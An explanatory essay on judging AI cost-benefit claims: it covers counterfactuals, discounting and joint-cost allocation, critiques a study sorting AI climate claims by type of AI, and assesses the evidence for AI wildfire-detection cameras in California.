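# How to weigh the harms of AI against its beneficial uses

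## What a cost-benefit claim about AI contains

Arguments over whether artificial intelligence (AI) does more good than harm usually rest on a cost-benefit claim, which is a claim that the gains from AI are, or aren't, worth the losses. Defenders point to systems that spot wildfires in camera images or help chemists find drugs, and conclude that the harms are worth accepting. Downey (2026), in *Data Center Debate Overshadows AI’s Real-World Gains*, described a similar report, according to which AI already saves lives, prevents crashes and catches fraud while the public argues about data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Critics answer that the good examples come from older techniques and that the new systems mostly do damage. A writer on the website illuminem grants that machine learning can help with diagnosis, drug discovery and fraud detection, but denies that these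 benefits are new. The title of MIT Technology Review's *Generative AI hype distracts us from AI’s more important breakthroughs* (2025) is a milder version of the complaint.

BusinessGreen's *Will AI be good or bad for the climate?* (2026) opens with two rival pictures of AI, as a villain with an endless appetite for electricity and as a forecaster of the next disaster. Both can be accurate, so finding out which effect is larger requires knowing which systems each side means and what it compares them with.

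### The kinds of AI in the dispute

Predictive machine learning systems learn from data to classify, detect or forecast one kind of thing. For example, a system can learn to detect smoke in camera images from labelled examples, without anyone writing a rule for recognising it. These older systems can also do harm. Courts in many places use criminal risk prediction tools to decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *AI Snake Oil*, evidence suggests that the tools are only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

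Generative AI learns from examples to produce new text, images, molecules or other content. It uses much of the same technology as predictive AI. According to Communications of the ACM, researchers traditionally used neural networks, which are webs of simple calculating units with adjustable connections, for pattern recognition before adapting them to generate content. One technique for generating content, the generative adversarial network, dates from 2014.

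A large language model (LLM) is a generative system that has learned from very large amounts of text. LLMs underlie general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which are chat products that companies sell for any use. Some generative systems are not LLMs. For example, a system that proposes new molecules may have learned only from chemical structures.

Training is the computation that fits a model to its data, and most of it happens before the model is released to the public. Inference is the computation that produces each answer when people use the model. Both take electricity, but the amount used for training doesn't depend on how many people use the finished model.

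### Net benefit

Cost-benefit analysis compares a decision with what would happen otherwise, adds up the gains and losses to everyone affected, and values as many of them as possible in money. Governments use it for roads, vaccines and pollution limits. The UK government's manual is *The Green Book* (2026), and its main steps apply to AI with little change.

An analyst starts with an option, something a person or institution could do or refuse to do. "AI" is too broad to be an option, but a fire service buying a camera system, a school allowing a chat assistant, and a council approving a data centre are all options. EFF, an American digital-rights group, similarly argues that regulation should look at a given use, by a given entity, in a specific context.

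The analyst then needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the system. The benefit or harm is the difference from it. The Green Book calls the counterfactual "business as usual", in which people go on pursuing their aims with the tools and budgets they already have. Outcomes that would have happened anyway are called deadweight, and only the remainder, called additionality, counts in favour of the option. An analyst who makes business as usual look worse than it would be makes almost any new system look attractive. The same rule applies to harms. If fraudsters would have emptied the same account with an ordinary phone call, the loss should not be counted against the voice-cloning software they used.

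The analyst must also decide whose costs and benefits count. The Green Book counts those of UK residents, with an exception for foreign aid. This choice matters a good deal for AI, since a data centre may pollute one country while its users live in another. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) describes an official analysis under the first Trump administration that left the worldwide benefits of lower greenhouse gas emissions out of its main estimates. Transfers of money between people who are counted cancel out. For example, a tax break for a data centre costs taxpayers what it gives the owner, so it makes society as a whole neither richer nor poorer, though it matters to the taxpayers.

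Net benefit puts these pieces together:

$$
\text{Net benefit} = \sum_{t} \frac{(B_t - C_t)_{\text{with}} - (B_t - C_t)_{\text{without}}}{(1+r)^t}
$$

$B_t$ and $C_t$ are the benefits and costs in year $t$, first with the system and then without it, and $r$ is the discount rate, which gives later years less weight.

Suppose a water company uses a predictive system to find leaking pipes. In one year it saves £10 million of water with the system, which costs £2 million. Without the system, the company's engineers would have saved £7 million at no extra cost by listening to the pipes at night. The net benefit is (10 − 2) − 7, or £1 million, though the company would probably publicise the £10 million figure.

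### Putting lives and side effects into the sum

Money is a convenient common unit because it lets an analyst subtract one kind of effect from another, but deaths are hard to express in money. The value of a statistical life is the amount that a group of people would together pay to remove small risks that add up to one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the group would pay $14.2 million, and on average the payment would save one of them. That is the official American figure for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). It is a price for risk and is not meant as the worth of a particular person. In its earlier *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), the department noted that people already weigh such risks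 when they choose jobs and buy products.

An effect with no money value tends to count as zero in the total. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, but kept counting the costs to industry. ABC News (2026) reported that the agency's reason was too much uncertainty. Its head, Lee Zeldin, wrote that it would still consider lives saved when it set limits. Hubbell and Krupnick reply that cost estimates are uncertain too, and that the agency's analysis includes only six lines on that. Their reply is convincing, because uncertainty justifies using a range of values for both costs and benefits. The omitted benefits are also large. In 2024 the agency estimated that one tighter limit on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring up to $46 billion in net health benefits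 in 2032.

Where no credible price exists, the Green Book calls for a count or, failing that, a description in words. Some frameworks don't use money at all. SCSP, an American think tank, pairs harms with benefits, such as "medical misdiagnosis" with "medical diagnosis", and has regulators score each from 1 to 5. Such scores can show a regulator which uses deserve a closer look. They can't be combined into a net benefit, because subtracting a 3 for privacy from a 4 for health has no meaning, and the user picks the weights. Others would set a limit on harm that no benefit can outweigh. The University of Ottawa's *The cost of intelligence* compares this to medicine, where a drug with too many adverse reactions is taken off the market even if it helps some patients.

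An external cost falls on people outside the transaction, such as the neighbours of a power plant. If the electricity for the leak-finding system came from a plant whose smoke did £1.5 million of damage to local health, the company's accounts would not change, but the net benefit would fall from £1 million to minus £0.5 million. That damage figure is unrealistically high for so small a system, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Gains can also be external, as when education benefits people other than the pupil.

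### Later years and the next query

Discounting gives a gain or loss less weight the later it comes. The Green Book uses a rate of 3.5% a year after inflation for the first thirty years, so £1,000 in year five counts as £842 today. For effects on life and health it uses 1.5%. The 3.5% is the sum of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people in the future will probably be richer and so gain less from an extra pound, and 1% for the chance of catastrophe (Freeman and Groom, 2026). Their *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, written independently for the Treasury, recommends 3% for most projects, including those affecting health. Oddly, the formula implies that a person who expects AI to make everyone much richer should discount its later gains more heavily.

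The 2003 US federal rules told agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set 2% for the next several decades, according to the National Law Review, but the White House budget office rescinded it in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. The choice of rate matters for AI. A benefit of £1,000 that arrives in twenty years, perhaps from a new drug, is worth £673 today at 2%, £503 at 3.5% and £258 at 7%. The cost of training the model that helped to find the drug is not discounted, because it is paid now. Discounting also shrinks the climate damage from today's emissions, most of which lies in the future.

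Average cost is the total cost divided by all units of use, and marginal cost is the cost of one more unit. In AI the two differ widely. *Artificial intelligence’s gold rush moment* cites industry estimates that building a data centre costs $10 to $15 million per megawatt of computing capacity, excluding servers. One more question to a chat assistant adds nothing to that construction cost and very little to the cost of electricity.

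Whether a claim should count the marginal cost or the whole cost depends on the decision. A student deciding whether to use an existing assistant should look at the marginal cost, while a government deciding whether to approve a new data centre should look at the whole cost, including construction. The Green Book excludes money already spent, known as a sunk cost, from decisions about what to do next, though the analyst should still ask whether the same machines could do something more valuable. The small footprint of one query is therefore the wrong figure for justifying a building programme. It is also wrong to charge a single query with a share of a finished building, although enough extra queries will eventually fill the building and lead to another.

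### Concentrated benefits and diffuse harms

The benefits that people cite for AI tend to be concentrated on identifiable people or events, such as a fire that crews put out early or a patient whose tumour a doctor caught in time. The harms tend to be diffuse, spread over many people so that each loss is small, uncertain or hard to trace, like a few pounds on an electricity bill or a slightly higher risk of lung disease downwind of a power plant. One reason is that the maker of a detection tool chooses a target, counts the successes and has every incentive to publish the count, while nobody has the job of adding up the side effects on the grid, the air and other people's inboxes.

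This skews attention towards the benefits. A family whose house survived a fire can appear on television. The Environmental Protection Agency expected its particle limit to prevent 4,500 deaths, but no doctor could name anyone it saved, because the limit lowers everybody's risk a little and the people it saves never find out.

The same bias can work against AI, since some of its harms are vivid and some of its gains are tiny for each person. A teenager who comes to harm after months of conversation with a chatbot will rightly be front-page news. But if ten million people each got £2 a month of value from quicker letters and clearer explanations, the total would be £240 million a year, and it would not make the news. Multiplying the size of the effect on one person by its probability and by the number of people corrects the bias in both directions.

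### What a judge of the claim has to ask

Anyone who wants to test a claim about the costs and benefits of AI can work through these questions in order:

1. Which kind of AI produces the gains, and does the same kind produce the losses?
2. What would have happened without it?
3. Does the evidence come from the system that gets the credit?
4. If the benefit has not arrived yet, how likely is it, and what is it worth today?
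5. Did the people who measured the benefit also look for harm, in the same trial?
6. Who gains, who loses, and does anyone compensate the losers?
7. What do general-purpose assistants deliver to the people who use them?
8. How much electricity, pollution and carbon does this use cause, as opposed to AI in general?
9. How large are the harms that nobody can trace to a single victim?
10. Which verdict holds up when some of the numbers on each side are guesses?

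## Decide which AI the claim is about

When a technology company defends its data centres by pointing to better wind forecasts, the forecasts may have little to do with the data centres. A fairly small system can forecast the wind, while most of the new data centres may serve chat assistants. If so, society could have the forecasts without the new data centres, and the value of the forecasts would not justify the data centres' harms. Critics call this defence a package deal because it treats two separable things as inseparable.

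The main attempt to check this objection concerns climate change. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) sorts the climate benefits that companies and institutions claim for AI by the kind of AI behind them. It was written by Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, for groups that campaign on fossil fuels and climate disinformation. Those groups have a side in the dispute, but Joshi posted the full spreadsheet of claims, so anyone who distrusts the sorting can redo it.

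### How Joshi sorted the claims

In September and October 2025, Joshi reviewed eight prominent sources: two chapters of a report on energy and AI by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body; four sources from Microsoft; Google's 2025 environmental report; and a paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and colleagues. Joshi looked for claims that an AI technology would reduce greenhouse gas emissions, including claims that it would make a climate solution cheaper or quicker to deploy. Joshi found 154 and coded each by the type of AI and the evidence behind it.

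The types came from the IEA, which distinguishes predictive AI, computer vision, physical AI (robots and self-driving cars) and generative AI. Joshi then split generative AI into "consumer" systems, such as ChatGPT, which are trained on vast amounts of public text and images and are open to any use, and "narrow" ones, which take a limited input and give a limited range of outputs. In the results, only the consumer systems count as generative, and everything else counts as "traditional".

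On this coding, 150 of the 154 claims (97%) concerned traditional AI and 4 concerned consumer generative AI. All four came from a sustainability playbook that Microsoft published in 2023. One was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster, which does not show a cut in emissions. Joshi found no case in which ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

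The evidence was thin for both types. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic work, 29% cited corporate publications, 8% cited news media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers, and 36% cited nothing. Where a claim had several references, Joshi counted the strongest. Some references were very poor. For example, the IEA's claim that AI had cut a cruise company's fuel use by 5% led to a website called Sailor Speaks, which names no human authors.

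For the harms, Joshi relied on scenarios from the energy company Schneider Electric, in which generative AI uses between six and fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. Together with the coding, these scenarios form the basis of the argument that traditional AI accounts for almost all the claimed benefits, while generative AI accounts for most of the electricity use.

### Having one without the other

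Joshi quotes two people who had already made this point. David Rolnick, who led a 2019 survey of ways machine learning could help with climate change, complained on social media about the sales pitch that AI uses a lot of energy but also helps the climate. Rolnick wrote that the helpful kind generally differs from the energy-intensive kind, and that "We can have the former without the latter". Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, compares "AI" to the word "transportation". That word covers both bicycles and rockets, and the usefulness of bicycles does not justify building rockets.

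Sasha Luccioni, who works on AI and climate at the AI platform Hugging Face and had no part in the study, made the same distinction in e-mc2.gr's news story *Claims that AI can help fix climate dismissed as greenwashing*. A Google spokesperson replied in the story that the company estimates emissions savings through a robust process and has published its method. That addresses the complaint about evidence but not the complaint about treating different kinds of AI as one, since even a perfectly measured saving from a solar-mapping tool would not be an argument for a chatbot.

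Joshi goes too far, though, in concluding that a net climate benefit from AI is "utterly implausible" because the benefits and harms come from separate technologies. Suppose that traditional systems cut emissions by 10 units and assistants add 4. AI as a whole then cuts emissions by 6. The assistants deserve no credit for the cut, and the world could have had all 10 units without them, but the total is still positive. Whether the real total is positive depends on the sizes of the two effects, which counting claims cannot establish. Joshi's doubts about the large published estimates of AI's climate savings do bear on those sizes, but they are a separate argument.

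### Testing the coding

The label "traditional" includes narrow generative systems, such as those that propose new molecules, which most readers would not expect. Joshi drew the line there because consumer systems run on a far larger scale, which is sensible when the question is about electricity. But the 150 claims can then be about any AI that is not a mass-market generative product, and someone who reads "traditional" as "older than generative AI" will draw the wrong conclusion from the 97%.

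Joshi's example of a narrow system is a chatbot trained only on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A few thousand pages of climate science are far too little text to teach a system fluent English, so such a chatbot would almost certainly be a general LLM with the reports attached, and would depend on the technology that the coding separates it from.

The type of AI was unclear in another 17 claims. Joshi classified them as "traditional" because none involved consumer generative AI. Even if Joshi was wrong about all 17, the traditional share would fall only to 133 of 154, or 86%, so the main result would still hold.

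Joshi coded claims about adapting to climate change separately, because they promise protection from its effects rather than lower emissions. This group would include wildfire warnings. None of the 18 claims involved consumer generative AI, so adding them back would raise traditional AI's share slightly, to 168 of 172. Joshi also left out Rolnick's 2019 survey, which does not claim that AI brings a net benefit. The survey appeared before consumer generative AI spread, so including its many examples would have helped Joshi's case. Neither exclusion suggests that anyone skewed the sample.

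The study has two more important limits. Its sources concern only the climate, so it doesn't show whether a chat assistant helps a student, a programmer or a patient. A product can be worth having even if it saves no carbon. The study also counts every claim equally, whether it concerns a single shipping line or a national grid, so the percentages don't measure how much carbon each kind of AI saves. They describe what a few institutions chose to publish, and half of the eight sources come from Microsoft.

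The most widely repeated figure comes from Beyond Fossil Fuels' press release *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), according to which 74% of the claims are "unproven". That figure covers every claim except the 26% that cited published academic work, so it includes claims that cited government reports or unpublished papers. A claim may be true without a citation, and the evidence cited for one may be a laboratory trial that nobody has repeated in the field. The accurate headline would have been that 74% of the claims cited no published academic paper. That is still a poor record for institutions making large promises, and a reader should give no weight to the 36% with no source until someone supplies one.

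A claim about the right kind of AI can still be unsound. Google estimated that rooftop solar installations in 2024 that used its mapping tool, a computer-vision system, would help to cut emissions by about 6 million tonnes over their lifetimes. It compared this with about 1,000 tonnes from running the tool's computations that year. Joshi found in the footnotes that the 6 million tonnes covered all the emissions the panels would avoid, including those avoided by panels that people would have installed without the tool. So the comparison attributes the whole reduction to the tool but counts only one year of emissions from its computing.

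### Where the line blurs

Several of the most celebrated scientific AI systems share methods with chatbots or image generators, so AI doesn't divide cleanly into old, useful systems and new, harmful ones.

Translation is the clearest case, because the transformer, the neural network design behind today's LLMs, came out of research on machine translation. Its main ingredient is attention, which lets the network weigh the other words in a passage as it processes each one. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) recounts that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention in 2015 so that a translation system could learn where in the source sentence to focus. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) then presented the transformer and tested it on English–German and English–French translation. Both modern machine translation and ChatGPT descend from that work, so it makes little sense to credit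 translation to an older, unrelated technology.

AlphaFold 2, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, is a predictive system that works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its central component, the Evoformer, is a derivative of the transformer, according to *Toward the appropriate interpretation of Alphafold2*. The primary paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), supports this. It describes attention-based layers and a training exercise in the style of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the network fills in hidden parts of protein sequences much as BERT filled in missing words. It also credits the success of attention in language processing with inspiring its use on proteins. In a blind test in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone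 was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, against 2.8 for the next best method.

AlphaFold 3 is generative in the strict sense. It uses diffusion, a method also common in image generators, in which a network starts with random noise and removes it step by step to produce a plausible result. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson, Adler and colleagues explain that a diffusion module replaced the part of AlphaFold 2 that built the final structure. They call the training "generative" because it yields a range of possible answers. The change introduced the familiar problem of hallucination, as the system tended to invent tidy structure in regions of a protein that have none. They greatly reduced this by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data.

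GenCast, a DeepMind weather model, also uses diffusion. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, place it in the family of methods behind "generative AI" for images, sound and video. Given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, it turns noise into a plausible state twelve hours later, and it makes a fifteen-day forecast in thirty of these steps. A generative method suits the task because different noise gives a different forecast, and fifty forecasts give a range of possible weather. Earlier machine-learning models were trained to minimise average error, so they tended to produce an average of the possibilities, which blurs a storm whose path is uncertain. Each GenCast forecast takes about eight minutes on one specialised chip. A later paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), uses GenCast as its baseline and also describes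 it as a diffusion model.

Joshi's example of predictive AI is machine learning that improves wind forecasts. GenCast forecasts wind power better than the leading conventional system, and it does so by generating samples. A coder using Joshi's scheme would classify GenCast as "traditional" whichever way they read it.

Protein language models draw most directly on LLMs. They are trained on proteins represented as strings of letters and generate new ones. Ferruz, Schmidt and Höcker (2022) write in *ProtGPT2 is a deep unsupervised language model for protein design* that the success of transformers at generating text motivated their work. ProtGPT2 follows the design of GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, but was trained on protein sequences instead of web pages. ProGen, another protein language model, was trained on 280 million protein sequences and used to design artificial enzymes. *From rules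 to foundation models*, a review of methods for designing RNA drugs, reports that some of these enzymes worked about as well as natural ones, even though their sequences differed widely from any known protein.

The claim that the benefits come from older machine learning and that generative systems only do harm is therefore false as stated. A narrower version holds up: the benefits people usually cite come from specialised systems, whether predictive or generative, while much of the new harm comes from general-purpose assistants.

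### Would the benefit survive without the assistants?

A benefit that would exist even if nobody had ever built general-purpose assistants can't be credited to them. This test does more to settle a particular case than any label.

| Benefit | What it shares with chat or image generators | If nobody had built assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke detection in camera images | Neural networks and chips | Survives |
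| AlphaFold 2's protein structures | Attention and BERT-style training | Survives, since it came first |
| AlphaFold 3 and GenCast | Diffusion | Very likely survives |
| New proteins from ProtGPT2 | The design of an LLM | Survives, but needs earlier LLM research |
| A chatbot for climate reports | Usually a general LLM | Mostly lost |
| A letter that ChatGPT drafts | Everything | Lost, or left to its user |

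AlphaFold 3 and GenCast both appeared after ChatGPT, so whether they depend on chat assistants is a matter of judgement. Based on their components, neither does. Price and colleagues built GenCast on diffusion methods dating from 2015 to 2022 and trained it on forty years of weather records.

The answer can also be "yes, but later" or "yes, but at a higher price". If money from assistants brought a weather model forward by two years, the assistants can be credited with only two years of better forecasts.

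The question applies to harms as well. Voice-cloning fraud relies on generative AI, but a criminal can commit it with a specialised program instead of a chat assistant. The courts' unreliable risk scores come from predictive machine learning, the supposedly harmless kind, so someone who gives assistants no credit for AlphaFold should not blame them for those scores.

### What the systems share

A better defense of the package deal than Google's is that the two kinds of AI share costs, so without the assistants the useful systems would be more expensive or never get built. How true this is depends on what they share.

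Shared methods are the weakest reason to credit AI assistants with the benefits of other AI. Once researchers publish a method, a weather laboratory can use it without taking anything away from a chatbot company. The transformer and the main diffusion techniques came before the assistants, so spending on assistants today can't have paid for them. That spending may pay for the next such method, and a defender of assistants can fairly count this as a benefit, discounted for the chance that the method never arrives.

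Chips are a stronger example of a resource that assistants and scientific AI share. Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips for about eleven days, and GenCast runs on a later generation of those chips. Heavy demand from assistants helps to pay for designing better chips, which scientists then use. The same demand can push up the price of chips and power for everyone else. Joshi lists finance, battery production and wind turbines among the resources that data centres draw away from the energy transition. Where that happens, sharing resources makes the useful work harder.

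Work on one AI can also help or hinder work on another through its effects on staff and revenue. Google DeepMind makes both the AlphaFold systems and the Gemini assistant, and its head, Demis Hassabis, is an author of both AlphaFold papers. Researchers who work on Gemini have less time for proteins. But if Gemini makes a profit, the company can hire more protein researchers, and if it loses money, the company may cut its protein research.

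Other harms come only from the assistant. They include the harms of powering each answer, housing the machines that produce it, and training that particular assistant, as well as the harm a conversation does to the person having it. A weather model causes none of these.

### Splitting the cost of a shared laboratory

A cost shared by several products is a joint cost, and accountants have several ways of dividing it. The method they choose can change which product looks worthwhile, as an example with invented numbers shows.

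A laboratory makes a weather model and a chat assistant. Its researchers, software and test machines would cost £40 million a year if it made only the weather model and £90 million if it made only the assistant. Making both costs £100 million, which is £30 million less than running two separate laboratories. Before laboratory costs, but after subtracting each model's electricity costs and harm to outsiders, the weather model is worth £28 million a year to society and the assistant £74 million.

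The stand-alone method divides the £100 million in proportion to what each product would cost by itself, which is 40 to 90. The incremental method ranks the products. The one that comes first pays its full stand-alone cost, and the other pays only what it adds. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids having to choose a ranking by averaging over every order in which the products could have joined. For the weather model, where $c$ stands for the laboratory's cost, this gives

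$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\,c(\text{weather}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[c(\text{both}) - c(\text{assistant})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 90) = 25
$$

and the assistant pays the remaining £75 million.

| Method | Weather model pays (£m) | Assistant pays (£m) | Weather model's net benefit (£m) | Assistant's net benefit (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | 30.8 | 69.2 | −2.8 | +4.8 |
| Incremental, assistant first | 10 | 90 | +18 | −16 |
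| Incremental, weather model first | 40 | 60 | −12 | +14 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 75 | +3 | −1 |

Each product passes under two of the methods and fails under the other two, though the laboratory is the same throughout. An advocate for either product can pick a defensible accounting rule that makes it look good. The assistant's critics would rank it first, arguing that it is the reason the laboratory is so large, and its defenders would reply that the weather model was there before it.

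Deciding what to build doesn't require any of these rules. The laboratory has four options, with net benefits of £0 for making neither product, −£12 million for the weather model alone, −£16 million for the assistant alone and +£2 million for both. The package deal is genuine here, because the laboratory is worth its cost only if it makes both products, and then only narrowly.

The answer changes if the weather model is worth £50 million and the assistant £55 million, with the laboratory's costs as before. Making both yields £5 million, so a company could truthfully announce that its AI does more good than harm. But making the weather model alone yields £10 million, because the assistant adds £55 million of value and £60 million of cost. A single total for "AI" hides the assistant's loss, which is why the package-deal objection can succeed even when the total is positive.

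Outsiders can rarely do this calculation for a real company. Joshi reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google each name AI as a cause of their growing energy use, but none discloses how much of the growth comes from AI computation. Still, the example illustrates that a defender of the package deal must show that the saving from sharing a laboratory, together with the assistant's own value, exceeds the cost and harm the assistant adds.

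### What the older uses can prove

The success of wildfire cameras and protein predictors is a good reason to build more of them. It doesn't directly support building more data centres for assistants, and any indirect support has to come through shared costs like those above, backed by figures. Nor does it count against assistants. Joshi found only four climate claims for consumer systems, all of them weak, which is fair evidence that assistants had done little for the climate by 2025. Judging whether assistants are worth having for other reasons requires measuring what they do for their users.

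The specialised systems show that attention and diffusion can produce accurate results that people had struggled to get by other means, so these methods are more than tricks for producing plausible text. But those results came from problems where predictions can be checked against a known answer. Price and colleagues trained GenCast on weather up to 2018 and tested it on 2019, and the judges of AlphaFold 2's blind test compared its predictions with unpublished structures. An assistant's advice on a divorce or a career can't be checked this way, so GenCast's accuracy is poor evidence for the assistant's. Likewise, the remedy for hallucination in AlphaFold 3 relied on many examples of what a disordered protein should look like, and nobody has anything equivalent for most of the questions that people put to a chatbot.

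The same care is needed when someone uses one system's harms to argue against another. A chatbot inventing a legal case is no reason to distrust a smoke detector, and a regulator who responds with a rule for all "AI" may burden smoke detectors without any benefit. A council's objection to the size of a data centre for assistants doesn't apply to a weather service that wants a few machines to run GenCast.

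## Ask what would have happened anyway: wildfire detection and forecasting

Smoke-detection software doesn't rely on chat assistants, but its benefit still depends on what would have happened without it. Someone usually notices a wildfire eventually, and firefighters put out most fires while they are small, so the software's benefit is only the damage prevented by its earlier alert.

At 2:33 one July morning, a camera flagged an unreported fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. According to Rogers in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires*, dispatchers checked the alert and sent engines, and crews put the fire out before it grew larger than 30 by 30 feet.

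AI wildfire detection or forecasting helps only if the system detects or predicts the fire, someone learns of it earlier than they otherwise would have, they act differently, less burns as a result, and what didn't burn has value. Any of these steps can fail. Someone may phone in the fire a minute after the alert, or no crew may be free. The fire might have gone out by itself, or burned only brush that the landowner meant to clear.

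Most published figures cover only detection or early warning. Pano AI, a San Francisco company that sells camera monitoring, counted 725 American wildfires that its technology detected in 2025. According to *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026), an Arizona utility that uses its cameras hears of fires on average about 45 minutes before the first emergency call. Researchers use similar measures. The main measure of speed in *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) is the share of fires found within an hour of ignition. In *WFDroneBench* (2026), a benchmark for placing sensors and routing drones, it is the average time to detection. Detection times are easy to log, but figures for what happens after detection need a comparison group, a model or a guess, because nobody can observe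 the fire that would have happened otherwise.

### How the systems detect and forecast fires

ALERTCalifornia is a network of more than 1,200 mountaintop cameras run by the University of California San Diego. Each camera turns full circle every two minutes, taking 12 photos, and can see 60 miles on a clear day. Since 2023, software has searched the images for smoke and alerted dispatch centres, where staff check each alert. Their answers, fire or not fire, become new training examples. The software had to learn to ignore steam from a geothermal field, and it still confuses some dust and cloud with smoke. The cameras can't see through mountains or into the bottom of a canyon.

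Pano AI's system works much the same way, except that the company's own analysts review the images before alerting a fire agency. It had more than 1,400 cameras in 17 states by August 2026, according to *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* (Tracy, 2026). The company charges about $50,000 a year per camera, including fire-risk analysis and a centre staffed around the clock.

Satellites cover land that no camera overlooks, but *Inside the race to spot wildfires before they spiral out of control* (Callaway, 2026) explains a trade-off in the existing ones. Geostationary satellites watch one region continuously, but from so far away that they miss small fires. Satellites in low orbit can detect small fires, but pass over a given place only three or four times a day. FireSat, a project of the non-profit Earth Fire Alliance, would avoid this trade-off by putting more than 50 satellites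 in low orbit, so that one is never far away. A prototype was launched in March 2025 and the first three full satellites in July 2026. The aim is to find a fire as small as a beach bonfire within 20 minutes of ignition, anywhere on Earth. With three satellites in orbit, this is still a design goal and does not yet count as a benefit.

Fire-danger forecasts estimate how likely a fire is to start or spread before there is any smoke to detect. Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) describes how researchers train forecasting systems on millions of past fires and on climate, vegetation and infrastructure data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses machine learning to estimate the probability of fire. Without these systems, officials would still have an older danger rating, which combines temperature, humidity, wind and rain in a fixed formula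 and already identifies hot, windy days as dangerous.

Forecasts also need a different test from alerts. An alert is right or wrong about one fire, but a 5% forecast takes many days to check, because it is accurate if fires follow on about one in twenty such days. Officials can respond to a forecast by banning campfires, moving crews closer or switching off power lines, but each response has a downside on days when no fire comes. Falconer (2026) notes in *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* that the worst fires are also the hardest to forecast, since there are few past examples to learn from. Falconer also describes a University of Washington team that predicts how several fires will develop and recommends where to send crews. Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service said of the potential of such work, "I don't think we know yet to what degree."

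### What California's figures measure

In 2024, 7,553 wildfires burned in the area protected by Cal Fire, the state fire agency. The cameras detected 1,668 of them, including 636 before anyone called 911. They were therefore first in 38% of the fires they detected, but in only 8% of all fires. The 8% figure measures how often the cameras gave the fire service information it didn't already have.

Sources conflict on how many fires the cameras detected before the public did in 2025. Phillip SeLegue, Cal Fire's intelligence chief, put the number at 915, according to Connecticut Public's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). But SecurityInfoWatch's *AI camera network expands wildfire detection across California* quotes him as saying that the system flagged 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any 911 call, which would make at least 1,800. CAL FIRE's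 *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion*, a page of achievements from 2019 to 2026, also gives 3,600 but without a year, so that figure is probably a running total. The early detections from 2024 (636) and 2025 (915) add up to 1,551, and the rest of the 1,800 could come from 2023 and early 2026. For 2025, 915 is therefore the safer figure.

Even a correct count of fires detected "before 911" doesn't measure the time gained, which can range from a few minutes to about two and a half hours. In cities, people with phones report fires almost as soon as they start. Cameras gain the most time at night in remote country, where there are fewer homes to save, although a remote fire can reach a town later.

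Counts of successful detections leave out false alarms. In the first two months of the 2023 pilot, the system raised 128 alerts before any 911 call, of which 77 turned out to be fires and 51, or 40%, did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* Checking an image takes little time, but SeLegue told Tracy that Cal Fire now starts sending resources as soon as it receives a detection, so a false alarm can tie up a crew. The current rate is probably lower than 40%, because the software has had three more years of corrections. It also varies with the season, since dust and clouds still cause false alarms when there are few fires.

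Cal Fire contributed at least $24 million to the network from 2019 to 2024, or $4 million a year on average. Divided by the 636 early detections of 2024, that is about $6,300 per detection. The website Live in the Future gets $37,736 because it divides all six years of spending by the detections from 2024 alone.

But $6,300 is too low, because utilities and other partners also contribute cameras and sites. By 2023 Cal Fire had spent about $20 million over four years and sponsored 201 of the network's 1,039 cameras. That is roughly $25,000 a year for each sponsored camera, though some of the money may have paid for equipment that the whole network shares. At that rate, the 1,240 cameras in the network in spring 2026 would cost $31 million a year, or about $34,000 for each of the 915 early detections in 2025. The website's figure is close to this only because its two errors roughly cancel.

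None of these sums is for the AI alone. The cameras existed before the software, and staff used to watch the footage themselves. Without the software, tired staff would still be watching it, and they would have spotted some of the 915 fires. The cameras also help commanders follow fires, which Craig Clements, a fire-weather scientist at San José State University, considers their biggest advantage. Someone deciding whether to keep the software should compare its price alone with the extra fires it finds.

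### Whether earlier warnings lead to smaller fires

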